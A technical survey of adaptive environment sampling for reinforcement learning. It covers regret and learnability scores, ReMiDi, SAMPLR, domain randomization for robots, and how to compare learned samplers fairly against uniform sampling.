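To reach an error rate of ε, the number of rounds only has to grow with log(1/ε). Let d measure how complex the family of possible models is, and suppose that the starting model, which supplies the practice answers, produces the correct reasoning for each problem with probability at least 1/C. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of answers that training has to generate falls from

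dC/ε  to  dC + d/ε

With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, the number of attempts falls from 100,000d to 1,100d, a factor of about 91. Finding a correct answer takes around C attempts, and the method does this only for the roughly d problems selected in each round. For the rest of the pool, it only checks whether the current models are right. A second theorem covers training on a teacher's worked solutions, where the number of solutions needed falls from about d/ε to about d.

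These results rest on the strong assumptions that the checker never errs, each problem has exactly one correct answer, and some model in the family answers every problem correctly. They also require the models to be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same problem. Rajaraman and colleagues extend only the result on worked solutions to models whose answers vary randomly, as those of real language models do, with a weaker guarantee of at least 60% accuracy on nearly all problems.

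The most important assumption is that the starting model can find a correct answer to every problem within about C attempts. So a failure in the theorem is a problem that the current models get wrong but the starting model can solve with enough attempts. If C were 1,000, GRPO with eight answers per problem would get no signal from most of these problems. The theorem supports making more attempts at failures, or using a teacher's help on them, but not giving them a larger share of a batch while still sampling eight answers for each.

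Even within the theorem, the problems with the most failures don't always get the most weight, because the weight depends on how likely the new model's vote is to decide the final result. Suppose there will be nine models and six have voted. A problem that two of them got right has a weight of 0.56, one that three got right has 0.38, and one that four got right has 0.06. If fewer than two got it right, the weight is zero, because a majority of the nine can no longer be correct.

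Rajaraman and colleagues describe DAPO as a heuristic version of their filter. Both stop spending effort on problems the model has mastered, but DAPO also discards groups with no correct answer, whereas the theorem's method would keep trying those problems. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover algorithms such as GRPO, which update one model continuously, and that their method gives up on problems the starting model can't solve. They say a second paper proves that, in a formal sense, practice on easier problems can bring those within reach.

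## When hard environments mislead training

A low score in an environment usually means that the agent needs more practice there, but it can also mean that no policy could do better or that the simulator has crashed. Uniform sampling runs a fixed share of its episodes in environments where practice can't help, while a sampler that favors hard environments may run most of its episodes in them.

### Environments that no policy can solve

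When Mehta and colleagues first ran active domain randomization on the lander, they let engine strength vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the task is almost impossible because the lander always hits the ground too fast. Uniform sampling would put 14% of episodes there. The learned sampler concentrated on that end of the range, and the agent's policy degenerated. The discriminator can easily identify these failed landings, and further training doesn't make them look more normal, so the sampler's reward stays high. The repulsion between particles evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

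After the lower limit was raised to 8, the sampler still preferred weak engines, but only mildly. The paper presents the failed run as a side benefit of the method, because the skewed sampling showed which part of the simulation was causing trouble before any test on a real robot. It adds that uniform sampling would have trained the agent on the same degenerate environments.

This reply is only partly convincing. The skew did lead them to a real mistake in the range. But it didn't show whether landing with weak engines was hard or impossible, because the sampler also leaned toward weak engines when it was working properly. They had to inspect the simulation to tell which. A plot of landing success against engine strength, made after an ordinary uniform run, would probably have pointed to the same region without ruining the agent. With eight parameters, there is also no single histogram to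 check.

A more specific warning sign is a region that takes up more and more episodes while the agent never succeeds there. A developer can then train a separate agent in that region alone. If this agent learns, the region is solvable, but its failure wouldn't show that the region is unsolvable, because some hard tasks are learnable only after practice on easier ones.

Narrowing the range takes little effort, but it can remove solvable environments too. An engine of strength 7 can't land the craft at default gravity, though it might at lower gravity. The alternatives are a score that gives no weight to impossible tasks, such as regret, or a required success rate like DORAEMON's.

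### Regret that practice can't reduce

Selecting environments by regret can also mislead training, as Monette and colleagues' pair of identical-looking mazes suggested. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that such mazes can stop all useful learning.

Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. The reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. If the agent always turned left, its regret would be 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right, so the teacher would keep choosing mazes with the goal on the right. The agent minimises its worst-case regret by turning at random, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in both versions. The same collection contains ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, so their regret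 can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent fails every one. A teacher that always picks the highest regret will therefore never choose an ordinary maze. The agent can still satisfy the minimax-regret criterion without learning to solve ordinary mazes, because its worst-case regret is 1 either way.

In one experiment, the agent chooses among 64 levers, of which one is correct. It gains 1 point for a right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one if it can see the answer, and the stakes rise to 10 points if the answer is hidden. Guessing when the answer is hidden earns −9.7 on average against a best possible score of 10, so the regret is 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. The robust version of Prioritized Level Replay, given exact regret, trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer.

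The authors' remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds:

1. Train the agent against a regret-maximizing teacher for a fixed number of steps, on the assumption that this is long enough to converge.
2. Set aside the environments that this teacher chose, along with any that the agent can't distinguish from them.
3. Start a new teacher on the remaining environments. Update the policy only in situations that could not have arisen in the ones set aside, so that its behaviour there stays the same.
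4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the example, the first round ends with the agent turning at random in the T-mazes, and the second moves on to ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the overall worst-case regret stays as low as possible and the worst-case regret among the remaining environments does not increase. With ReMiDi, the agent always chose the correct lever when it was visible. In a robotics version, some environments required an arbitrary action that the agent could not know. A simulated ant trained with ReMiDi reached a return of 257, compared with −50 under Prioritized Level Replay.

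ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of observations could occur in which environments. The experiments computed this exactly, which would be hard for a real robot. The tests were also designed to contain irreducible regret, which the paper says hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical regret estimates are so inaccurate.

Switching to learnability wouldn't help, because a success rate of one half gets the highest possible score. Learning progress would help, given enough rollouts to measure it, because results in the T-maze stop changing. Reserving a share of draws for uniform sampling takes even less compute and would keep the agent training on ordinary mazes, although most of its training would still be wasted. In the training log, the signs of this problem are that a few environments dominate the sampling while their regret stays flat and held-out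 results stop improving.

### The wrong odds for a hidden fact

Suppose an agent bets on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A correct bet on heads pays 1, a correct bet on tails pays 2, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Betting heads earns 0.9 on average and betting tails earns 0.2, so the agent should bet heads. It then loses only when the coin lands tails, so a sampler that favors games the agent loses will choose tails more often. Once half of the training games are tails, betting heads earns 0.5 and betting tails earns 1. The agent switches to tails, and after training it earns 0.2 per game on the original coin instead of 0.9. During training, the sampler may also shift back toward heads, since the agent now loses those games.

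*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this matters when the agent has to act before it can find out the hidden fact. If the agent can see the coin, or can infer the hidden fact from what has happened so far, the best action doesn't depend on how often each outcome came up in training. Varying the lander's engine strength is therefore mostly harmless, provided that the policy has a memory, because the agent can tell the strength from one burn. Uniform sampling causes the same problem wherever the real frequencies aren't uniform.

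The simplest correction is to let the teacher choose everything except the hidden fact, which the program draws at its true odds. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent had to get through up to eight locked rooms and then eat an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%. A correct apple gave a reward of 3 and a correct banana gave 10, so the banana had the higher expected reward, 3.0 against 2.1. Agents trained on random levels plateaued at about 1.0 because they struggled to get through the rooms. Prioritized Level Replay did worst because its choice of correct fruit kept swinging back and forth. The agent did best when the teacher controlled only the rooms.

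But if the teacher can't choose the hidden fact, it can't give the agent extra practice on rare dangers. The paper's second example is driving on black ice that the agent can't see. Ice is much less common than clear road, but the agent should still be able to handle it. SAMPLR lets the teacher pick icy tracks and corrects what the agent learns from them. At every step, it copies the car's physical state into a second simulator, redraws the ice there according to the true odds given what the car has met so far, and applies the agent's action. The agent learns from the result in the copy, while the original car continues along the teacher's track.

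In the experiment, ice covers 6% of tiles on an average day, with the daily rate drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution. Suppose the teacher has picked a track with 60% ice, and 4 of the first 10 tiles were icy. The estimated rate is then (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or 19%, so about 19% of the tiles ahead in the copy are icy. The agent practises in the middle of an icy stretch but learns to expect only as much ice as the evidence justifies.

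The authors tested the agents on longer Formula 1 tracks, with ten training runs per method:

| Icy tiles | Random tracks | Prioritized Level Replay | The same, with ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did no worse on ordinary days and much better on icy ones. Prioritized Level Replay unexpectedly gave the agent too little ice, so a biased sampler can make an agent too confident as well as too timid. The bias probably arose because clear tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret.

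The method requires reliable knowledge of the true odds and a simulator that can jump to any state. It also runs a second simulation alongside the first. A developer who doesn't know the true odds can at least log how often each hidden outcome comes up in training and compare that with whatever field data exist.

### Unrealistic combinations and too much variety

Some solvable settings describe machines that could not exist. For example, a body has three principal moments of inertia, which measure its resistance to rotation, and none can exceed the sum of the other two. A long thin robot shin might have moments of 1, 1 and 0.1. Multiplying all three by the same random factor never breaks this rule, but multiplying each by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 breaks it 81% of the time.

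*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) warns that inconsistent values of this kind can make the simulation unstable, and that the resulting policies may fail badly on real robots. It instead samples values in a different set of coordinates, where every point corresponds to a physically possible body. According to Muratore and colleagues, most randomization methods offer no such guarantee, and no research has suggested that physically implausible simulations are useful. The conversion takes some mathematical work for each type of robot. It also does not exclude combinations that are physically possible but very unlikely, such as a heavily loaded robot with its weakest motors on the slipperiest floor. A sampler that favors difficult environments will presumably select these combinations often.

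Even realistic variety can be excessive, because wide ranges encourage caution that also affects the ordinary robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how closely a humanoid followed its commanded forward speed after training with three sets of ranges. The typical error was 0.20 metres per second with the reference ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The reference ranges had been tuned for this trade-off, so it is unsurprising that they did best. The more interesting result is that narrowing the ranges did more damage than widening them.

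*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five widths of randomization range on 18 simulated tasks with three learning algorithms. Near ordinary conditions, a little randomization often helped, but widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. The effect varied with the task and the algorithm, so no single width is right in general.

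Training a robot doesn't always require randomized physics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Laikago without it, and the policies worked on the real machine. In simulation, the policies for one gait stayed upright with about 20 kilograms of added mass, and the one tested on the real robot stayed upright with 8. Randomizing parameters that weren't causing trouble made the policies more conservative with little gain in robustness. Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on the hardware and counted ten seconds without a fall as success, so their tests show little about speed or precision. They recommend using simulation to find which parameters break the policy, and randomizing those.

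For precise or fast tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real machine first and randomizing only the remaining uncertainty. This takes time on the hardware, and the randomized range will be too narrow if the measurements are wrong. An agent's excessive caution is easy to miss in an average over all environments, so *Physical AI* advises reporting results for separate groups of conditions. A simple check for such caution is to compare the agent at default settings with one trained on narrower ranges.

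### Forgetting and narrow sampling

A network that trains only on the environments it currently finds hardest may lose skills it learned earlier. Uniform sampling doesn't fully prevent this, since the pusher agents trained that way still got worse at slippery pucks, but a narrow sampler also stops collecting the data that would reveal the loss. Many methods therefore reserve some episodes for other environments. ALP-GMM and DiCode reserve a fifth of training. The collapse of LSDR's early version is good evidence that the sampler needs this broader data, but it doesn't show that such data prevents the agent from forgetting.

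Zhu and colleagues have their image-based agents revisit easier levels as they advance. A fixed share of practice goes to the current level, and the rest is split among earlier levels, with exponentially less for those further back. If level 3 gets 70% and each further step back divides the share by e (about 2.7), levels 2, 1 and 0 get 20%, 7% and 3%. The full curriculum improved results, but it changes several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to revisiting.

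Variety can also do harm. The same researchers collected 200 types of environment and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on all of them or on subsets, using the same total computation each time. Their selection method adds environments one at a time, favouring those that need new abilities and penalizing those that resemble earlier choices or whose gradients point in the opposite direction. The table gives results, out of 100, on environments the model hadn't trained on.

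| Training environments | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random within categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by the full method | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 chosen without the penalty for conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

With 200 types, each gets less practice, which may explain part of the weak result but not why 30 selected types beat 30 random ones. The penalty for conflict seems to matter most, so a diversity term that only spreads the samples out may leave the conflicts in place. However, the selection requires 8,000 recorded attempts, 40 in each environment, and a strong language model to label the abilities in them.

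Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, address forgetting more directly with a method that saves checkpoints and returns to them. They train a four-legged robot in simulation and sort its environment parameters into seven groups, such as motor strength, mass and outside pushes. Each phase goes as follows:

1. Widen the range of one group and leave the others as they were at the last checkpoint.
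2. Train the policy, then check that it can cope with the new range. Episodes must last at least 85% of the maximum length, and the robot must follow its commands closely enough.
3. Test the policy in the checkpoint's environments too. It may lose at most 5% of its former reward there, and it must still follow commands about as well.
4. If the policy passes everything, save a new checkpoint. Otherwise reload the old one and later try a smaller step, 40% of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one.

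If the robot has mastered bodies up to twice the normal mass and fails at three times, it next tries 2.4 times. A failure doesn't rule out later success. In one run, the robot failed with a wider range of motor strength at about 4,500 iterations but later mastered a much wider one.

Without the return to checkpoints, the robot couldn't reliably stay upright in the hard range, and training on the wide ranges from the start failed as well. Across 1,509 phases from 65 runs, the mastered range went on to grow after 86% of the phases that passed every test. It grew after 56% of the phases in which the policy passed in the new range but had got worse in the old environments, although episodes in these phases were slightly longer. The method itself may cause some of this gap, because it takes smaller steps after a failure. Still, long episodes in a new environment are not enough to show that training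 is going well.

The drawback is that returning to a checkpoint discards whatever the policy learned in a phase that failed a test, and 853 of the 1,509 phases failed at least one.

Bai and colleagues also found that widening fewer groups worked better in the hardest test, which shifted all seven at once. Robots trained on four groups succeeded in 36.8% of trials, against 28.1% for all seven, over five training runs each. The seven-group version was better when only friction, inertia or the starting position changed. They chose the four groups partly from results on the same kind of test, which may have inflated the four-group score. A method they label "ADR" scored 14.7%. They cite Mehta and colleagues for it but describe ranges that widen adaptively, so the score is not evidence about active domain randomization.

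### Broken environments

Software failures can make an agent look weak. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks in both a spreadsheet and an email program when the software works, but the email program crashes in half of the attempts. The recorded success rate for email is then 30%, so a sampler that favours weak areas will send the agent there more often. The score stays low because the crashes continue.

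*UI-Mate* (2026), a system from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team that operates desktop applications from screenshots, guards against this. It discards attempts spoiled by environment failures, then calculates a success rate for each domain, or type of application, from recent valid attempts. A domain can count as weak only if it has enough valid attempts, a low rate of environment errors, and a success rate clearly below the overall average.

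The sampler splits each batch into two parts. One follows the normal mix of tasks. The other draws from weak domains, up to a limit for each, and favours tasks with both recent successes and recent failures, because the model learns nothing from groups with equal rewards. If there is too little data or no domain qualifies, the second part also follows the normal mix.

In the example, discarding the crashed attempts would by itself bring the email program back to 60%. Excluding the whole domain is still sensible, because longer tasks have more time to crash, so the remaining attempts may be mostly at short, easy tasks. But the agent then gets no extra practice in a domain with unreliable software, even if it really is bad at it.

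A faulty checker can cause the same confusion without any crash, because the agent appears to fail when the checker rejects a correct result. *UI-Mate* therefore tests whether each checker rejects a plausible wrong result and accepts a correct result reached in a different way. Simulated robots need similar care, since numerical errors can throw a robot into the air even when the policy is not at fault.

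### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One region takes more and more episodes without a success | Train a separate agent there | Narrow the range, or use a score that ignores impossible tasks |
| A few environments keep the same high regret while held-out results stall | See whether they look alike but need different actions | Set them aside as in ReMiDi, or reserve uniform draws |
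| The agent bets on rare outcomes, or ignores them | Compare hidden facts in training with their real frequencies | Draw them at true odds, or correct the updates as in SAMPLR |
| Simulated bodies behave erratically | Test the parameters for physical consistency | Draw only from consistent combinations |
| The agent is slow or imprecise in ordinary conditions | Compare it with an agent trained on narrower ranges | Measure the real system and vary less |
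| Results in earlier environments get worse | Retest the policy in them regularly | Mix in earlier environments, or return to a checkpoint |
| One domain stays weak despite extra practice | Count crashes and checker errors separately | Discard faulty runs and stop extra sampling until repaired |

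## Testing a learned sampler against uniform sampling

A learned sampler adds code, tuning and new ways for training to go wrong, so it has to beat uniform sampling by enough to justify the added complexity. Whether it does depends on the task, the range of environments and, to a surprising degree, how researchers set up the comparison.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The test distribution should be fixed before training starts, because a sampler tends to do best on tests that resemble the environments it samples most often. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) compared seven curriculum teachers with random sampling. One of them, self-paced deep reinforcement learning, did significantly worse than random sampling in 11 of 15 experiments. It shifts the student's training tasks toward a bell-shaped target distribution, but the test tasks came from a uniform one, so the result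 probably reflects the choice of tests more than the quality of the teacher.

Both methods should also get the same amount of simulation, including steps used only to score environments. Mehta and colleagues, for example, did not count the reference episodes in their million-step budget. The result of the comparison can depend on whether simulation is measured in steps or hours, so it helps to report both.

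Both methods also need tuning, because a badly chosen learning rate can lower a baseline's score by several points, as Koyluoglu found with language models. Romac and colleagues tried the same number of configurations for every teacher. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the agent's learning algorithm with uniform sampling and kept those settings for all methods, which if anything favours uniform sampling.

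The number of independent training runs matters more than the number of test episodes, because a bad run lowers the results of all its episodes. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With five runs per method, a difference between two methods has to be about 6 points to be statistically significant. With 32 runs per method, 2 points are enough.

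Significance tests don't rank samplers by average performance. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots with fourteen samplers, five runs each. On one robot, the best method averaged 91.2% success. A variant of PAIRED averaged 70.3%, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Training on easy terrain averaged 90.2% with very little variation between runs, and was significantly worse than the best method.

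The results should cover performance on average, in the worst cases and under ordinary conditions. Gilewicz and colleagues include a test on flat ground to catch robots that have become worse at plain walking while learning to cross rough terrain.

### Measuring the worst cases

Average success can hide a few environments where an agent always fails. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time in every environment has the same average as one that always succeeds in 95% of environments and always fails in the rest.

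| Environments counted | Success of X | Success of Y |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 95% |
| Worst 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Worst 10% | 95% | 50% |
| Worst 5% | 95% | 0% |

A customer who wants a robot for one particular warehouse should probably choose X. With Y, there is a one in twenty chance that the robot never works there.

Rutherford and colleagues measure this difference with conditional value at risk, applied to success rates:

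1. Draw 10,000 random environments, all of them solvable.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes in each.
3. Select the share with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 5%.
4. Run the agent again in the selected environments, and report only the new success rate.

They do this separately for each training run and then average the results.

The rerun is necessary because the lowest scores come partly from bad luck. Agent X does not perform badly in any environment, yet its success rate in the lowest-scoring 5% would be about 77% over the first ten episodes. In the rerun, the rate returns to about 95% because the new episodes were not used to select those environments.

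Fewer episodes per environment make the bias worse. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 environments that each have a true success rate of 50%. If the worst quarter is selected and scored on the same four episodes per environment, its success rate appears to be 19%. They instead test every environment in two separate passes, select the worst ones on one pass and score them on the other, then swap the passes and repeat.

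A smaller error in the opposite direction remains. Some environments are selected only because the agent was unlucky in them, and they displace harder ones. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time in 1% of environments and 95% of the time in the rest. With ten episodes per environment, about a sixth of those selected as the worst 1% would be ordinary ones, and the rerun would give a success rate of about 57% instead of 50%.

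The restriction to solvable environments also matters, because every agent would score zero on impossible ones and those zeros would fill the tail. A program can check whether a maze is solvable by searching for a path to the goal, but there is usually no such check for a walking robot on random terrain.

The measure tests each agent on its own worst environments, so it doesn't show whether two methods fail on the same ones. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also count the environments that one method solves more often than the other.

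### Why the replay methods chose poorly

Rutherford and colleagues first found that Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, then the leading methods, did no better than uniform sampling when four robots shared a map in their simulator, JaxNav. The robots have to reach goals on a map of 11 by 11 metres using laser range readings.

To find out why, they examined the scores in the version with one robot. They took the best agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay and collected 2,500 environments, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent again in each environment and compared the scores with learnability and success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that environments the agent had already mastered could score as high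 as useful ones.

This check used a single agent, and the slight correlation it found is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The environments that the methods stored for training are better evidence. The figures here are averages over training and three runs.

| Environments | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by Prioritized Level Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
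| Stored by Prioritized Level Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random draws | 69% | 0.01 |
| Random draws with the highest learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The replay methods mostly stored environments the agent could already solve, although they were meant to find ones where it could still improve. The environments they chose scored barely higher on learnability than randomly drawn ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is the cause, because both scores depend on its prediction of the agent's return, which is hard to make when the robot sees only its surroundings. The last two rows come from a different agent, trained with their own method.

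### Sampling for Learnability

Their remedy, Sampling for Learnability, measures success directly instead of relying on the critic:

1. Draw 5,000 random environments and run the current policy for 2,000 steps in each.
2. Calculate the success rate p in each environment and keep those with the highest p(1 − p), for example the top 1,000.
3. Train the agent for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 environments, some from this collection and the rest random.
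4. Discard the collection and return to step 1.

For the single robot, the best results came from training only on the collection, with no random environments mixed in.

Scoring takes more simulation than training. For the single robot, each round of scoring uses ten million steps, while the fifty updates between rounds use about 6.6 million. Yet a full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for uniform sampling, because the scoring runs in parallel and doesn't update the network. If simulation were the bottleneck, training would take about two and a half times as long as with uniform sampling.

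Rutherford and colleagues tested the method in four domains:

- With one robot, all methods had similar average success, but Sampling for Learnability did better over a wide range of worst-case percentages.
- With four robots, it clearly beat the other methods on both random and hand-designed maps.
- In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. Sampling for Learnability was ahead in the worst cases.
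- In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and the goal change from task to task, it beat uniform sampling and Prioritized Level Replay both on average and in the worst cases.

They used ten training runs per method for the single robot and Minigrid, and five for the others. They matched computing time for the single robot and XLand-Minigrid, but matched the number of updates for four robots. On the same graphics card, a four-robot run took about 25 hours with their method and 18 with ACCEL, so the extra time may account for part of their method's lead there.

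For the single robot, they also tried a score that is normally unavailable. They sampled only solvable environments and scored each by its failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret when every environment is solvable. This worked as well as Sampling for Learnability, but the same score did poorly when the sampler could also choose impossible environments.

Another experiment changed the shape of the learnability curve. Giving the same score to every environment with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than scoring by p(1 − p), but still beat the replay methods for the single robot and in XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping environments that the agent always or never solves. For the single robot, a curve that peaked at 60% success did slightly better than one that peaked at 50%, and one that peaked at 99% did badly. These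 tests used only three runs each.

The advantage also depended on how difficult the environments were. With half the usual number of obstacles, Sampling for Learnability still performed better on the single-robot task, where steering is difficult even on open maps, but in Minigrid the methods performed nearly the same.

Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and acknowledge that the method needs fast simulation. Like Prioritized Level Replay, the method needs random draws to include useful environments. The paper introduced both the method and the worst-case test it did well on, so results from other groups are especially valuable.

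### How much comes from starting easy

Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen samplers that chose terrain for five four-legged robots, which walk without seeing the ground. Eight environment parameters set the slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. A separate difficulty setting scaled the terrain from flat (0) to the full drawn values (1). Every sampler got the same number of simulator steps, including those used for scoring, but the steps that the PAIRED methods used to train their second agent did not count toward this limit.

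The study includes two controls that most earlier work lacks. One draws terrain uniformly and then reduces it to a tenth of full difficulty. The other gives each terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1. Neither control adapts to the robot's results, so they show how much a sampler can gain just from easier terrain.

The terrain curriculum, which is common in robotics, adjusts difficulty based on the robots' performance. It starts each terrain at a fairly low difficulty, raises it by a tenth when at least half of the robots there succeed, and lowers it when they cover less than half the commanded distance.

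The table gives success rates for two of the robots. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. "New" means types of structured terrain, such as regular staircases and trenches, that no sampler included in training.

| Sampler | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Uniform, a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
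| Uniform, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Prioritized Level Replay (robust version) | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| The same, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, uniform sampling from easy environments did as well as the terrain curriculum. If full difficulty had been the only baseline, the whole 27-point gain on Go1 would have seemed to come from the curriculum adapting. On new terrain the curriculum did better, although mixed difficulty came within about 3 points of it on Go1.

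Uniform sampling lost even at full difficulty, on the distribution it had trained on. It also lost at a quarter of full difficulty, but that test favors samplers that train on easy terrain. Across the 20 combinations of robot and test set, uniform sampling was never the best method or statistically tied with the best. The terrain curriculum was best or tied in 13 combinations, and ACCEL in 11.

The range of terrain probably explains much of this. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the range to suit a robot called W01-TEK, so that full-difficulty terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. With that robot, uniform sampling reached 84.5% on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, less than 7 points behind the best method. With Go1 and Barkour, which found the same range much harder, it was 29 and 39 points behind. W01-TEK also trained for fewer steps, so the comparison isn't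 exact. Still, a gap as large as Barkour's is a reason to check the range before building a teacher.

Replacing positive value loss with learnability slightly lowered success on random terrain for four of the five robots. It raised success on new terrain for all five, though by less than 3 points for three of them. These results support learnability less strongly than those of Rutherford and colleagues, but they don't test the full method. The benchmark only adds the learnability score to Prioritized Level Replay and doesn't rebuild the collection from thousands of fresh environments.

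Testing on only one robot could have been misleading. The PAIRED variant whose runs were unstable on W01-TEK had the highest average success rate on new terrain with the robot Spot, at 23.2% against 9.9% for uniform sampling, but it succeeded on only 0.1% of the same tests with Go2. The paper makes many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a narrow lead on a single test is weak evidence that one method is better.

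### How much depends on prior knowledge

*TeachMyAgent* has far more training runs, 32 per method in most tests. A simulated walker crosses tracks with stumps, and five variants each pose a different problem for the teacher. In one, nearly 80% of the tracks are impossible. In another, the program twice erases what the student has learned during training. Romac and colleagues repeated the tests with different amounts of expert knowledge, such as where the easy tasks are and what return counts as success.

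With full expert knowledge, automatic domain randomization and the goal generator of Florensa and colleagues were among the three best methods on three of the five problems. Without an easy place to start, automatic domain randomization beat random sampling on none of the five, and the goal generator beat it on only one. When the solvable tasks were scattered among impossible ones, automatic domain randomization did significantly worse than random sampling even with full knowledge, because its range couldn't grow past the impossible tasks. Teachers that followed learning progress reached nearly the same final results with or without expert knowledge, but learned faster with it.

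A harder test had six parameters and randomly gave the student the body of a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee. Over 48 runs, the best methods again needed no expert knowledge. Two teachers performed about as well as random sampling, and automatic domain randomization did significantly worse. With the climbing body, no teacher got the student to master more than 1% of the test tasks, although the student could learn to climb well when training covered only a suitable part of the task range.

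Portelas, one of the two lead authors, had earlier developed ALP-GMM, a learning-progress method that did well here, and the stump tracks come from that work. The results therefore aren't wholly independent, but they are more convincing than the original paper's because the tuning budgets were equal and there were many runs.

### Learning progress against intermediate difficulty

Pappalardo and colleagues compared three samplers on the same learner in October 2026. The agent plays Craftax and trains on 256 goals, from holding one piece of wood to reaching the last floor of the game. One sampler draws goals uniformly, another favours goals whose success rate has recently changed, and the third favours goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%. The two adaptive samplers draw 20% of their goals uniformly.

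When all goals were equally important, the learning-progress sampler beat both alternatives over five runs. It also beat them with a second version of the agent, which can use behaviour it has learned for other goals. The researchers tuned the settings with the learning-progress sampler and then used them for the other samplers, which may have favoured learning progress. They took the limits of 10% and 90% from earlier work without adjusting them. But most of the changes they tried during tuning had only a modest effect, so the bias is probably small.

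Rutherford and colleagues did not test learning progress, so this doesn't contradict the navigation results. But it is evidence against treating intermediate difficulty as the best choice everywhere.

When only one goal mattered, training on that goal alone ended with zero success for each of four hard goals, such as reaching the dungeon or placing a furnace. Sampling by learning progress did well on one of the four but reached 2% or less on the other three, where there was little or no progress to follow. Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model, before training, which goals would help with which others. With this information, success on those three goals rose to 44%, 17% and 79%, although results varied widely between runs.

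### Oversampling rare hard settings

In *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Koning (2024) tested the effect of hard settings more directly. The agent must swing a pendulum of varying mass and length upright and hold it there. The simulator can calculate how a small change in mass or length would affect the predicted return. Every five steps, the method shifts both slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return, so the agent spends more time with pendulums it handles badly.

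Koning tried this with three starting distributions: a narrow bell curve, a uniform distribution, and an artificial one that rarely produces the difficult settings. Average success over a grid of 256 test settings improved with all three, with nine training runs per method. The gain was largest with the artificial distribution, as expected if a sampler helps mainly by correcting a shortage of hard examples. In a further test with the bell curve, the full method had the highest average, but the difference wasn't significant.

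For a pendulum with two parameters, drawing both uniformly would fix most of that shortage without extra computation. The artificial distribution is more relevant to simulators with many interacting parameters. With the thesis's default settings, the method also simulates 16 extra steps per shift, so the agent's five steps require 21. Koning calls the procedure complex, difficult to tune and, in some configurations, much slower than ordinary domain randomization.

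### When a learned sampler was worth the cost

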